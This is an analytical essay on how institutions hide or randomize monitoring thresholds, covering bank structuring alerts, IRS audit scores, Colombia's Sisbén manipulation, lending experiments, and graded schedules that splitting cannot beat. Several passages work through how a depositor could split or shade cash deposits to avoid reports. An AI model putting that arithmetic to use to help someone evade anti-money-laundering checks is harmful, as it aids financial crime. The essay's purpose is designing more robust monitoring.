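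This bound assumes that the prober faces no penalty for setting off an alert. If the monitor shuts him out at the first alert, finding the exact value can take up to 999 trials. If it shuts him out at the second, he needs at least 45 trials to be sure of finding it, because *t* trials with no more than two alerts can distinguish at most 1 + *t* + *t*(*t* − 1)/2 values. Penalties for setting off alerts thus protect the threshold much better than extra digits do, unless the prober can keep coming back under new names, as the man with 30 SIM cards could. The prober also may not need the exact value, because a fixed threshold that lets an amount through once will do so again.

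### Hiding the answer

Probing a hidden threshold depends on learning which attempts were flagged, so withholding that information can matter more than hiding the threshold. Under US law, a bank and its employees must not tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have filed a suspicious activity report on it. The regulation also forbids them to disclose information that would reveal the report's existence. A bank that receives a subpoena for such a report must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN.

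A customer usually knows when a bank is going to file a currency report, because the teller has to collect identifying details. He can still back out, as Ratzlaf did at some banks. A suspicious activity report comes with no such warning. If nothing happens after an unusual series of deposits, the customer can't tell whether the bank missed it or has already reported him.

The bank's other actions can still reveal the report to the customer, for example if it starts asking questions or closes the account soon afterwards. Some monitors cannot hide the outcome at all. A lender, for instance, has to tell applicants whether they will get a loan. The ban on disclosure also harms customers whom the bank wrongly suspects, because they have no opportunity to explain.

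For more than fifty years, the Internal Revenue Service has used a hidden score whose results reveal very little. Its computers rate individual tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and staff choose which high-scoring returns to examine. The agency acknowledges this rating, known as the DIF score, but keeps the formula secret. Philip and Susan Long sued for the data behind it and won a partial victory in a federal appeals court in 1979. Congress responded in 1981 by allowing the agency to withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

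An individual taxpayer files once a year, so it would take ten years to learn whether ten returns were selected for audit. Each result is also a poor guide to the threshold, because the agency audits people for other reasons and staff pass over some returns with high scores. A firm that prepares thousands of returns sees many more results, but the agency audits well under 1 percent of individuals in a typical year, so nearly all of the results are the same. Outsiders can't easily judge how much gaming the secrecy prevents, because the law protects the evidence from disclosure.

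### Colombia's welfare score

In the early 1990s Colombia began using a survey called Sisbén to select people for welfare programmes. Interviewers went door to door, and software turned the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest possible family to 100 for the least poor. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could receive subsidized health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

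Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how local politicians misused this system. The working paper behind the article, Camacho and Conover (2010), uses records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. At first, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, so politicians could please voters simply by interviewing them. The number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections.

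Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the number of people at each score showed no statistically significant drop at the threshold of 47. From 1998 it dropped sharply there, with many more people at or just below 47 than just above it, and the drop grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. In most municipalities, then, someone must have changed the answers rather than just typing in a lower score, which is easier to do if you know how much each answer counts. Camacho and Conover also identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a national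 survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Since inventing answers took no more effort for a score of 31 than for one of 47, this kind of cheating would not make scores pile up at the threshold.

The 1999 recession made many Colombians poorer, but it can hardly have lowered scores to exactly 47. Scores calculated with the same formula from national household surveys in 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on benefits, showed no drop at 47. The release of the formula is a more plausible cause, but residents were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians a stronger reason to lower scores. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

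Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had their scores changed. That was about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the original score had ranked them wrongly.

In 2003 the government began a second survey with a new questionnaire and a new formula, which it kept secret. Officials could no longer calculate which answers would bring a family to the threshold. But individuals still manipulated the new survey, according to a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that Camacho and Conover cite. Families could guess without the formula that it helped to look poor, and even under the first survey there were stories of people hiding their belongings. It is unclear how much the secrecy achieved.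 The government also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities, which might explain any fall in cheating by officials.

### A rule shown to some people and hidden from others

An experiment can separate the effect of secrecy from other changes. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to how closely their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person.

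In some weeks, participants learned only which characteristic the app was guessing. In others, they also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see how changing their behaviour would affect their payment. In one example from the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Anyone who saw this formula could raise her payment by texting less and calling more, which would reveal nothing about her income or intelligence.

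The researchers judged each formula by how close its payments came to the correct ones. Showing people a standard formula reduced its performance by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The researchers also tested formulas designed to withstand gaming. To design these, they had first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, such as the number of calls they made, to see which behaviours were easy to change. Showing participants the robust formulas reduced performance by only 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points), so secrecy made less than half as much difference as it did for the standard formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis, put the loss for robust formulas at about 8 percent.

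The experiment tested secrecy under conditions that favoured it. Participants saw their payment only after the week ended, and no participant received a hidden formula for a characteristic after seeing an open one for the same characteristic. A real lender's customers can compare their experiences for years. The payments also rose and fell gradually, so the results don't show how close people would get to a single cutoff.

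The value of secrecy also depends on what the formula measures. The researchers' model of behaviour predicts that revealing a standard formula for guessing income would raise the typical payment error from $3.57 to $3.88, while revealing one for guessing intelligence would raise it only from $4.97 to $4.99.

Many companies keep a formula secret and update it regularly as people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this updating with invented data, in a case they chose because gaming could do a lot of damage. After each update people responded to the new formula, and it soon performed badly again. The formulas alternated between relying heavily on an easily changed behaviour and relying on it very little. After about 1,000 updates the average squared error was still above 1,000, compared with about 7 for a formula that anticipated people's responses from the start.

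### When uncertainty reduces gaming

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for keeping people uncertain to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it.

In their own model, an employer wants a worker to divide his effort fairly evenly between two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the pay formula is open, the worker puts too much of his effort into the easier task. If it is opaque, he knows that one task will count for more, but not which one.

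Suppose a worker has ten units of effort to spend on two tasks. One will pay $8 per unit and the other $2, and either task is equally likely to be the one that pays $8. If he puts all his effort into one task, he earns either $80 or $20, while dividing it equally earns him $50 for certain. Both plans pay $50 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide his effort, while one who doesn't mind risk will do the easier task.

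Under an opaque scheme, the employer must pay the worker more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues proved that some open scheme always does better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is too comfortable with risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. But the best opaque scheme beats every open one they consider when, for example, the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks.

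The same reasoning partly applies to bank alerts. A customer who doesn't know whether alerts depend on the size of deposits or their frequency has a reason to keep both low. But uncertainty most affects people who dislike risk, and an anxious shopkeeper probably dislikes it more than a professional launderer does.

### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also cause errors when the decision-maker has adjusted its rule for how it expects people to respond, but people can't see the rule and respond to a guess instead. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. A positive price means that publishing the rule would reduce errors.

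In Braverman and Garg's example, people will raise their scores by up to two points, so a published cutoff of 52 admits exactly the qualified people, those who start at 50 or above. If the cutoff of 52 is hidden and everyone believes it is 50, the people at 50 and 51 see no need to raise their scores and are rejected. With one person at each score, hiding the cutoff adds 2 errors in 100. If everyone instead believes the cutoff is 55, the people at 50 and 51 think they can't reach it, so they don't try and are still rejected. People at 53 and 54 also raise their scores to 55 unnecessarily.

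Hiding a cutoff can reduce errors. When a cutoff of 50 is published, unqualified people at 48 and 49 game their scores up to 50 and get in, but if it is hidden and nobody tries to game it, there are no errors. Secrecy helps here because the decision-maker did not allow for gaming when setting the cutoff.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping a rule secret must increase errors if it changes enough people's results. Let *e* be the error rate of the open rule, and *E* the share of people whose result changes because they have to guess the rule. With only two possible results, each change either corrects an error or creates one. Changes can correct errors for at most a share *e* of people, so they must create errors for at least *E* − *e*. The error rate therefore rises by at least *E* − 2*e*. If the open rule is wrong about 5 percent of people, secrecy increases errors whenever it changes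 the results of more than 10 percent. Everyone whose result changes would have been accepted under the open rule but is rejected under the hidden one.

To estimate the price of opacity, Ghalme and colleagues ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Each simulated borrower tried to learn the rule from a sample of earlier decisions, then changed details such as the amount requested. With small samples, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when borrowers had seen 4,096 decisions, because many of them moved in the right direction but stopped just short of the line.

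Borrowers with little information fared worst. When samples were small, the hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified borrowers whom the open rule would have accepted. In another exercise, borrowers learned from their contacts on the site. One borrower who would have been approved saw mostly rejections among her contacts, so she changed her application and was turned down. Real borrowers may be more cautious or better advised than these simulated ones, but some will certainly know fewer people who can tell them how the lender decides.

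This problem is smaller when the monitoring is meant to detect crime. A lender that has raised its standard needs good borrowers to know how to meet it, while a bank doesn't want customers to adjust their deposits to avoid its alerts. If the bank set its threshold to suit the deposits people would make if there were no threshold, keeping it secret makes people more likely to make those deposits.

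### Fair notice

People who could face a penalty or lose a benefit have a strong claim to know the rule in advance. Björkegren and colleagues note that European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Camacho and Conover could check millions of Colombian scores because they had the formula, but a family that failed to qualify under the secret formula could not check its own score.

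Defenders of secrecy can reply that the duty is public even if the detection method is secret. Taxpayers must by law report all their income, and the agency uses the secret score only to help decide whose returns to examine. Someone who reports everything doesn't need to know how the score is calculated. The offence of structuring is likewise public, and a bank that reveals its alert settings mainly helps people who want to commit it.

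This is a good answer for tax audits but a poor one for Sisbén, where the score itself decided who received health insurance. A family just above the threshold had broken no duty, and there was no separate public rule for it to follow. The answer is also less convincing when an alert itself has serious consequences. If a bank closes a petrol station's account because ordinary takings keep setting off alerts, the owner loses the account despite obeying every rule he could have known about, and the bank may be unable to tell him why.

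An independent inspector can deal with part of the objection by examining the hidden settings on the public's behalf. TIGTA's partly blacked-out audit of structuring cases revealed a serious problem without disclosing how to avoid detection. But by the time it came out, most of the owners whose cases it criticised had already forfeited their money.

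## Randomized thresholds and random checks

A hidden threshold can be gamed once somebody learns the number. Randomizing leaves less to hide, because people can know the odds without knowing what will happen to a particular transaction. A bank could draw the threshold at random and flag any amount above it. It could also check randomly chosen transactions of any size.

### A cutoff drawn at random

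Suppose a bank's software picks a random cutoff between $5,000 and $10,000, with every value equally likely, and flags any cash deposit above it. A $9,000 deposit has an 80 percent chance of being flagged, because $9,000 is four fifths of the way up the range.

The chance of flagging the man with $27,000 depends on how often the software draws a cutoff. If it draws once and keeps the result, his three deposits of $9,000 all pass or all fail, so the chance of a flag is still 80 percent. If it draws a new cutoff for each deposit, the chance that all three pass is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the bank flags at least one 99.2 percent of the time. The table shows his other options, with each extra trip again costing $40.

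| Number of deposits | Amount of each | Chance of avoiding a flag, one cutoff for all | Chance of avoiding a flag, new cutoff each time | Cost of extra trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | 20% | 0.8% | $80 |
| 4 | $6,750 | 65% | 18% | $120 |
| 5 | $5,400 | 92% | 66% | $160 |
| 6 | $4,500 | 100% | 100% | $200 |

If he knows the range, he can make six deposits of $4,500 and avoid any risk. The $5,000 floor is now the fixed threshold, and staying below it becomes more attractive when the bank draws more often. If avoiding a flag is worth $400 to him, he does best with five deposits when the bank draws once, but with six when it draws repeatedly. The bank could remove the floor, but it would then flag some deposits of a few hundred dollars.

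Drawing a new random cutoff each day protects against leaks and probing, because no one can work out Tuesday's cutoff from a deposit that got through on Monday or from an employee who leaked Monday's cutoff.

The protection fails if the customer can see the result and back out, as Ratzlaf did at some banks. He could then keep returning with $9,000 until the bank drew a cutoff above that amount, which would take five attempts on average. A fixed hidden cutoff of $7,000 would have stopped him every time. A bank that redraws its cutoff has to hide the result from the customer or treat a cancelled deposit as flagged.

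### A random check at any size

Suppose the bank checks one deposit in ten at random, whatever the amount. The chance of at least one check is 10 percent for a single deposit, 27 percent for three, and 95.8 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰) for thirty, so splitting a sum into more deposits now increases the risk of a check.

On its own, this rule would encourage the man to deposit all $27,000 at once and accept a 10 percent risk. The bank would therefore want to keep the $10,000 threshold and add random checks below it. His safest plan would then be to make as few deposits as possible, each just under $10,000, so deposits would still cluster there.

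Random checks at this rate would hardly deter him either. If avoiding a report is worth $2,000 to him, a 73 percent chance of success is worth about $1,460, far more than the $80 his extra trips cost. The bank would have to check about two thirds of all deposits below the line to make splitting not worthwhile. This assumes that a check leads to nothing worse than the report he wanted to avoid. If he could lose the whole $27,000 when a deposit was checked, checking one in ten would be more than enough to deter him.

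The odds are much worse for someone with more money. A launderer with $270,000 needs thirty deposits of $9,000, and has only about a 4 percent chance of making them all without a check. But a café that banks its takings on 21 days a month also has an 89 percent chance of at least one check. To tell the two apart, the bank's employee needs to see the account's history, because she can learn nothing from a single deposit of $900. If the launderer has used thirty helpers at different banks, a check exposes only one of them.

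### Why chance can beat every fixed rule

Braverman and Garg showed that randomness can help when people react to the monitor's rule, because it reduces what they gain by changing their data. If nobody reacted, random checks would be wasteful, since the monitor ignores some of what it knows about each transaction.

In their simplest example, half the population has a score of 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has a score of 2 and is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the Jury accepts only people with a score of 2, everyone with a score of 1 raises it to 2, so the Jury accepts everybody and is right half the time. A higher cutoff would reject everybody, because no score is above 2, and the Jury would still be right half the time.

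Suppose instead that the Jury accepts everyone with a score of 2 and tosses a coin for those with a score of 1. Moving up now raises a person's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 percent. That gain is worth 0.5, the same as the cost of moving, so nobody has a reason to move. The Jury is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, so its accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent.

A randomized rule can even separate people who could swap scores without any effort. In another of their examples, a third of the population is at each of the scores 1, 2 and 3, and only those at 1 are unqualified. Moving from 1 to 2 takes no effort, and moving from either to 3 takes effort equal to 0.9 of the value of being accepted. No fixed rule can be right about more than two thirds of people, because anyone at 1 can pass for a 2. A randomized rule that accepts everyone at 3, nobody at 2 and a tenth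 of those at 1 is right about 97 percent. The people at 2 move to 3, while those at 1 stay because moving would raise their chance of acceptance by only 0.9, which isn't enough to justify the effort.

This is a strange way to treat the people at 2, who must put in effort almost equal to the benefit of being accepted. If that effort counts as a loss, the randomized rule's score falls from 97 percent to about 67 percent, the same as accepting everybody.

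Braverman and Garg define "efficiency" as accuracy minus the effort of qualified people. In their main theorem, they assume that moving to a lower score takes no effort and that moving in stages never takes less effort than moving directly. They prove that, under these conditions, at least one rule that maximizes efficiency gives nobody a reason to move.

The proof converts any other rule into one of this kind. Let *f*(*y*) be the chance of acceptance at score *y*, and *c*(*x*, *y*) the cost of moving there from *x*. The new rule gives a person at *x* the chance

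*g*(*x*) = the largest value of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*.

That is their chance of getting in from the best position they could have moved to, minus the effort of moving there, and they now receive it without moving. Unqualified people are no more likely to get in than before, so errors about them can't increase. Qualified people may be less likely to get in, but their loss is never greater than the effort they save.

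In the example with a fixed cutoff of 52, the cutoff is perfectly accurate but makes the people at 50 and 51 spend effort worth 1 in total. A randomized rule can reduce the total loss to two thirds by accepting everyone at 51 or above, two thirds of those at 50 and one third of those at 49. The benefit of each extra point is then no greater than the effort needed to gain it. The randomized rule is less accurate, however, because a qualified person at 50 is rejected one time in three unless she makes the effort to gain another point.

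A cutoff drawn at random from a range can do the same for cash. Suppose avoiding a report is worth $20 to a shopkeeper, and each $100 he leaves in the till costs him $2 in added risk of theft. If the bank picks its cutoff uniformly at random between $9,500 and $10,500, holding back $100 lowers his chance of a report by 10 percentage points. That is worth $2 to him, which only offsets the risk of theft, so he gains nothing by holding the money back. But for someone who values avoiding a report at $2,000, the range would have to be $100,000 wide, and the cutoff would do little to distinguish large deposits from small ones. Braverman and Garg proved more generally that the best achievable efficiency never rises when it becomes easier for people to change what is measured about them. Their model covers only people who change a single value, so it applies to shading but not to splitting.

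### Sticking to the announced odds

These benefits depend on people believing that the Jury will use the odds it has announced, but the Jury has a reason to abandon them. In the coin-toss example, nobody changes their score, so the Jury can see who is qualified. If it then drops the coin toss and accepts only people with a score of 2, it is right every time instead of three times in four. But people who expect this will raise their scores, and accuracy will fall back to 50 percent.

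Braverman and Garg proved that this commitment problem arises in their model whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Once people have responded to the randomized rule, the Jury could do better still by switching to another. The problem gets worse when many institutions judge the same people, as with university admissions. A single university has little influence on how applicants prepare, so it gains if it stops randomizing while the others continue.

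A bank that used random checks would be similarly tempted to drop them. If the checks deterred splitting, they would mostly turn up innocent customers, and a manager might reasonably ask why the bank was paying for them. Staff would also be tempted to skip checks on customers they had known for years. A regulator could require the checks, which would help as long as someone made sure they took place.

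As a remedy, Braverman and Garg propose giving the Jury less precise information. Suppose people with a true score of 2 always show a 2 on the test, while those with a true score of 1 show a 2 half the time by luck. The Jury can then use a fixed rule and accept everyone who shows a 2. An unqualified person already has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, so raising the true score isn't worth the 0.5 it takes, and accuracy is again 75 percent. The Jury isn't tempted to switch rules, because it never sees the true scores.

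Noise can also make a rule fairer between two groups when gaming is harder for one than the other. In their model, when the Jury picks the single cutoff that is most accurate overall, that cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group, whether gaming is harder or easier for that group, because the larger group counts for more in the overall accuracy. With enough noise nobody games, so the difference in difficulty no longer matters and the rule is equally accurate for both groups. In some cases overall accuracy improves too.

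A bank counts cash exactly, whereas an exam score is already noisy because it depends partly on how the candidate slept. The bank could add a random amount to each figure before comparing it with the threshold, but its staff could still look up the real figure, which brings back the commitment problem. To prevent this, another body would have to add the random amounts before the bank's monitoring staff saw the data. That seems impractical for cash, although an institution could more easily decide not to collect certain details about its customers.

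### Switching between several rules

A monitor can also choose at random between quite different rules. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) extended the theory to rules that use any number of characteristics, with a fresh draw for every decision. The best randomized rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a randomized rule that gives one option a probability of 100 percent. They also showed that as the sample of past cases grows, errors shrink at the same rate for learned randomized rules as for learned fixed ones.

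They also argue that the best randomized rule is strictly better if even the best fixed rule makes some errors and there are at least two equally good fixed rules that people can't game with the same response. For example, an exchange might have one alert for the size of trades and another for their frequency. A customer who can change only one has to guess which alert will apply.

This claim needs a further condition, because the proof counts every failed attempt to satisfy a rule as a gain in accuracy. Suppose a lender has only two rules, one requiring a credit card and the other a store account, and getting either costs applicants three quarters of what a loan is worth to them. Nearly all applicants are good borrowers, and both rules misjudge the few who aren't. Under either fixed rule, the good borrowers pay the cost and get their loans. If the lender instead picks a rule by coin toss,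 getting the card or the account gives them only a 50 percent chance of a loan, so they get neither and the lender wrongly turns them away. The lender therefore does better with one fixed rule. The simulated Prosper borrowers who had to guess a hidden rule had much the same problem.

As with hidden rules, this is less of a problem for an exchange watching for evasion, because the exchange mostly benefits from confusing people who try to adapt.

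### Announcing the result of the draw

When people act, they may know only the odds, or they may also know which rule was drawn. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares the two cases. In its model, a learner, which plays the same part as the Jury, classifies people one at a time and tries to make few more mistakes than the best fixed rule would have. An adversary chooses who comes next, and each person can change their data to one of several neighbouring positions.

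The learner can do very badly when people know the odds but respond before the rule is drawn. In one version of the model, where a person can have up to 20 neighbouring positions to choose from, the learner may be forced to make ten times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule. When people see the drawn rule before they respond, some methods bring the average number of extra mistakes per person close to zero over time. If an adversary picks the whole sequence of people in advance, the extra mistakes grow roughly with the two-thirds power of the number of people. Ignoring constants, that would be 100 extra mistakes among 1,000 people but only 10,000 among a million.

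People know the odds in both cases, so the improvement comes from telling them which rule was drawn. The learner can then predict how each person will respond to that rule. The learner also occasionally announces that it will accept everybody. Nobody then has a reason to change their data, so the learner sees the true data and can work out how each possible rule would have performed. The adversary still has to choose the next person before the draw, so the randomness still protects the learner from the worst possible sequence.

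These results don't justify publishing a bank's cutoff each day, because customers would deposit less than that. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed rule after people have gamed it, and even that rule may perform poorly for cash deposits. Occasionally accepting everybody would show a cryptocurrency exchange what people trade when they have nothing to avoid. It would also be risky, because launderers could save up their trades for that day, whereas people in the model can't choose when they arrive.

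### Speed checks and crackdowns

The same question of what to announce comes up when police have too few officers to watch every road. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers as a metaphor for school examinations, where teachers may cover only what they know the test will ask. He concluded that the best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and how much it costs to monitor, and that incentives should be concentrated on those who find it hard to do what is wanted. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test requires.

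Suppose, for example, that police can watch one of ten roads, and speeding is worth $20 to a driver on each road. If the fine is $100 and the location is secret, the expected fine on any road is $10, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the location works better, because drivers slow down, though only on that road. If the fine is $300, the expected fine under secrecy rises to $30, and drivers slow down on all ten roads. Secrecy is then much better, because an announcement would still slow drivers on only one road.

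A bank with very few staff to check deposits might therefore do more good by announcing that it checks every deposit of a certain kind. This only works if people can't easily avoid the check by doing something else. Some customers did that when the 2025 border order covered only certain ZIP codes.

Police can concentrate their effort in time as well as place. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) explains why police alternate between ordinary enforcement and short periods of intense surveillance, or crackdowns. An earlier draft, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2004), describes police choosing the crackdown periods at random but announcing them in advance, so drivers know when one is on.

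Suppose police can check 5 percent of cars on average, and drivers slow down only if the chance of a check is at least 20 percent. If police spread the checks evenly, no one slows down. Checking 20 percent of cars on one day in four, and announcing which day, uses the same resources and stops speeding on a quarter of days. If a 4 percent chance were enough to slow drivers down, spreading the checks evenly would be better. Eeckhout and colleagues found that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for various police aims, including minimizing the crime rate.

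They tested the theory's implications on traffic data from the Belgian police and found support for them. They also used the model to estimate how much speeding additional resources would deter. Choosing the crackdown periods at random helps with this estimate because, if crackdown days are otherwise like other days, a difference in speeding reflects the extra enforcement. Researchers then don't have to wait for an outside event to change police budgets.

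This evidence about announced bursts of checking applies only partly to cash deposits. Few drivers will postpone a journey to work until a crackdown ends, but a launderer can hold on to his cash. If a bank announced a month of intensive checks, it might mainly change when he deposits it.

### Random screening of cryptocurrency trades

Nershi's proposal for cryptocurrency exchanges is closer to random checks on trades of any size. A computer would select trades for identity checks, with a probability that depends on their size. She argues that this would be cheap and easy, and would make screening harder to avoid without raising costs for exchanges or customers. Someone laundering a large sum might escape detection on some trades but would have a high chance of being caught at least once.

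The cumulative argument is especially strong here because an exchange screens each customer only once. If each trade had a 10 percent chance of triggering the check, the exchange would screen just over half its customers by their seventh trade and 90 percent by their twenty-second. Most occasional small traders would avoid the paperwork, but anyone who split a large sum into dozens of trades would almost certainly have to show identification.

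Her claim about costs holds only if the exchange reduces screening somewhere else. An exchange that still screened every trade of 1,000 or more and added random checks below that would have more work. To keep the total the same, it would have to leave some larger trades unscreened, which the FATF's standard doesn't allow.

The larger problem is that a customer may refuse to identify himself when asked. If he can cancel the trade and try again, he needs only about 33 attempts on average to complete thirty trades without screening. To prevent this, the exchange would have to freeze his account until he complied and stop him from opening another under a different name, which is hard to do before it knows who he is. Nershi presents random screening as a potential solution but did not test it.

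### Equal treatment and proof of a fair draw

Under a random rule, two people who did the same thing can be treated differently. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical characteristics. Geary and Gouk accept that existing regulations may limit the use of randomized rules, and suggest that regulators may need to rethink those regulations.

One reply is that everyone in the same position faces the same odds, and the monitor can publish them. This is a reasonable defence of a random check that takes a customer a few minutes at the counter, but a weak one for randomly refusing a loan to a qualified borrower, who loses something important and did nothing to deserve worse luck than her neighbour. It therefore seems better to choose whom to check at random and to base any serious consequence on what the check finds.

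Random checks can be easier on customers than alerts because they imply no suspicion. A petrol station whose ordinary takings keep triggering an alert will fall under suspicion every week. Random checks are also easy to explain, since "the computer picked your deposit, and it picks one in ten" is complete and true. But that explanation doesn't help a customer avoid the next check. Customers also have to trust that the selection really was random, because a prejudiced employee could single someone out and claim that the computer had picked them.

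Auditors can test for this by counting the checks. If the bank handles 10,000 deposits and checks one in ten at random, it should check about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A total of 850 would be strong evidence that staff had skipped some. Counting checks by branch or type of customer would show whether employees had been choosing people themselves, provided the groups were large enough.

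An auditor could also verify each draw. At the start of the month, the bank could choose a secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the number, but it would no longer match if the bank changed the number. To decide whether to check a deposit, the software would combine the secret number, the deposit's serial number and the result of a public lottery drawn after the fingerprint was published. Because the bank couldn't predict the lottery result, it couldn't choose a secret number that spared particular customers. At the end of the month, the bank would give the secret number to the auditor, who could repeat every calculation.

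This would also help solve the commitment problem, since a bank that quietly returned to a fixed cutoff would leave a record that didn't match. But anyone who obtained the secret number during the month could predict which deposits the software would select, so until the bank changed the number, a leak would be as damaging as it is for a hidden threshold. An auditor would still have to read the files to find out whether staff had looked properly at those deposits.

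## Graded thresholds and schedules that splitting cannot beat

With a random cutoff, nobody knows which side of the line a deposit will fall on. With a graded threshold, the burden or scrutiny rises with the amount, smoothly or in small steps, instead of jumping at one cutoff, so a person gains very little by lowering a deposit by a few dollars. This works well against shading, but many graded schedules still reward splitting a deposit into smaller ones.

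### Removing the jump

Economists distinguish a notch, where the burden jumps, from a kink, where only the rate at which it rises changes. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) sets out both for a tax. Suppose the rate is τ₀ up to an amount *k* and τ₁ above it. With a notch, the higher rate applies to the whole amount, so a person with *y*, somewhere above *k*, pays

τ₁*y*.

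With a kink, the higher rate applies only to the part above *k*, and the person pays

τ₁*y* − (τ₁ − τ₀)*k*.

The difference, (τ₁ − τ₀)*k*, is the size of the jump. If the rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent at £250,000, the jump is 2 percent of £250,000, or £5,000.

The size of the jump in burden at a threshold limits how much people will hold back to stay below it. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay $20 to avoid a report, and each $100 he leaves in the till costs him $2 in added risk of theft. If the whole burden applies once a deposit reaches $10,000, he will hold back up to $1,000 to stay below that amount. If it rises in four steps of $5, spaced $500 apart, he will never hold back more than $250. If it rises smoothly by no more than $2 for each $100 deposited, he has no reason to hold back anything.

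### When splitting stops paying

Splitting needs a separate condition. Let *r*(*x*) be the burden on a transaction of amount *x*, and leave out the cost of extra trips for the moment. A person with a total of *X* can divide it into parts *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on up to *x*ₙ. Splitting never pays if, for every total and every way of dividing it,

*r*(*X*) ≤ *r*(*x*₁) + *r*(*x*₂) + … + *r*(*x*ₙ).

The table applies this to the man with $27,000, using invented burdens.

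| Burden on each deposit | One deposit of $27,000 | Three deposits of $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 above $10,000, otherwise nothing | $20 | $0 |
| $1 per $1,000 | $27 | $27 |
| $1 per $1,000 up to $10,000, then $3 per $1,000 on the rest | $61 | $27 |
| $3 per $1,000 up to $10,000, then $1 per $1,000 on the rest | $47 | $81 |

Splitting defeats the single threshold. It doesn't change a proportional burden, because the parts add up to the same total however he divides the money. The schedule in the third row has no jump, yet splitting more than halves the burden, because each small deposit starts again at the low rate. Splitting reduces the burden under any schedule that rises faster than proportionally.

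Splitting a sum can't reduce its total burden if the burden per dollar never rises as the amount grows. The whole sum *X* carries a burden of *r*(*X*)/*X* per dollar, and each part carries at least as much per dollar, so the parts together carry at least *r*(*X*).

Unfortunately, a schedule that splitting cannot beat must place some burden on even small transactions. If a deposit of $27,000 carries a burden of $20, a deposit of $270 has to carry at least 20 cents, or someone could reduce the total burden by dividing the money into a hundred parts. The random cutoff with a $5,000 floor failed because anyone willing to make enough small transactions could stay below the floor.

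However, each extra part costs *c* and splitting carries an expected penalty *P*, so splitting *X* into *n* parts brings no gain exactly when *r*(*X*) is at most the total burden on the parts plus (*n* − 1)*c* + *P*. A monitor can therefore safely exempt small amounts when the burden on large ones is modest and each extra transaction is a nuisance. An exemption for electronic transfers is much riskier because extra transfers take little effort.

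### A chance of checking that splitting cannot lower

The same approach works when the burden is a chance of being checked. Suppose the monitor checks a transaction of amount *x* with probability

*p*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*kx*),

where *k* sets how intensively it checks, and makes a separate random draw for each transaction. The chance that a transaction escapes is e^(−*kx*). Independent chances multiply, so the chance that every part escapes is

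e^(−*kx*₁) × e^(−*kx*₂) × … × e^(−*kx*ₙ) = e^(−*kX*).

The chance of at least one check is 1 − e^(−*kX*), however the person divides the total amount of money *X*.

Suppose the monitor chooses *k* so that it checks half of all $10,000 deposits. A $30,000 deposit then escapes a check with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If the customer splits the $30,000 into ten deposits of $3,000, each has an 81.2 percent chance of escaping, and all ten escape with probability 0.812¹⁰, which is also 12.5 percent.

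| Amount | Chance of a check |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.7% |
| $1,000 | 6.7% |
| $3,000 | 18.8% |
| $9,000 | 46.4% |
| $10,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 | 87.5% |

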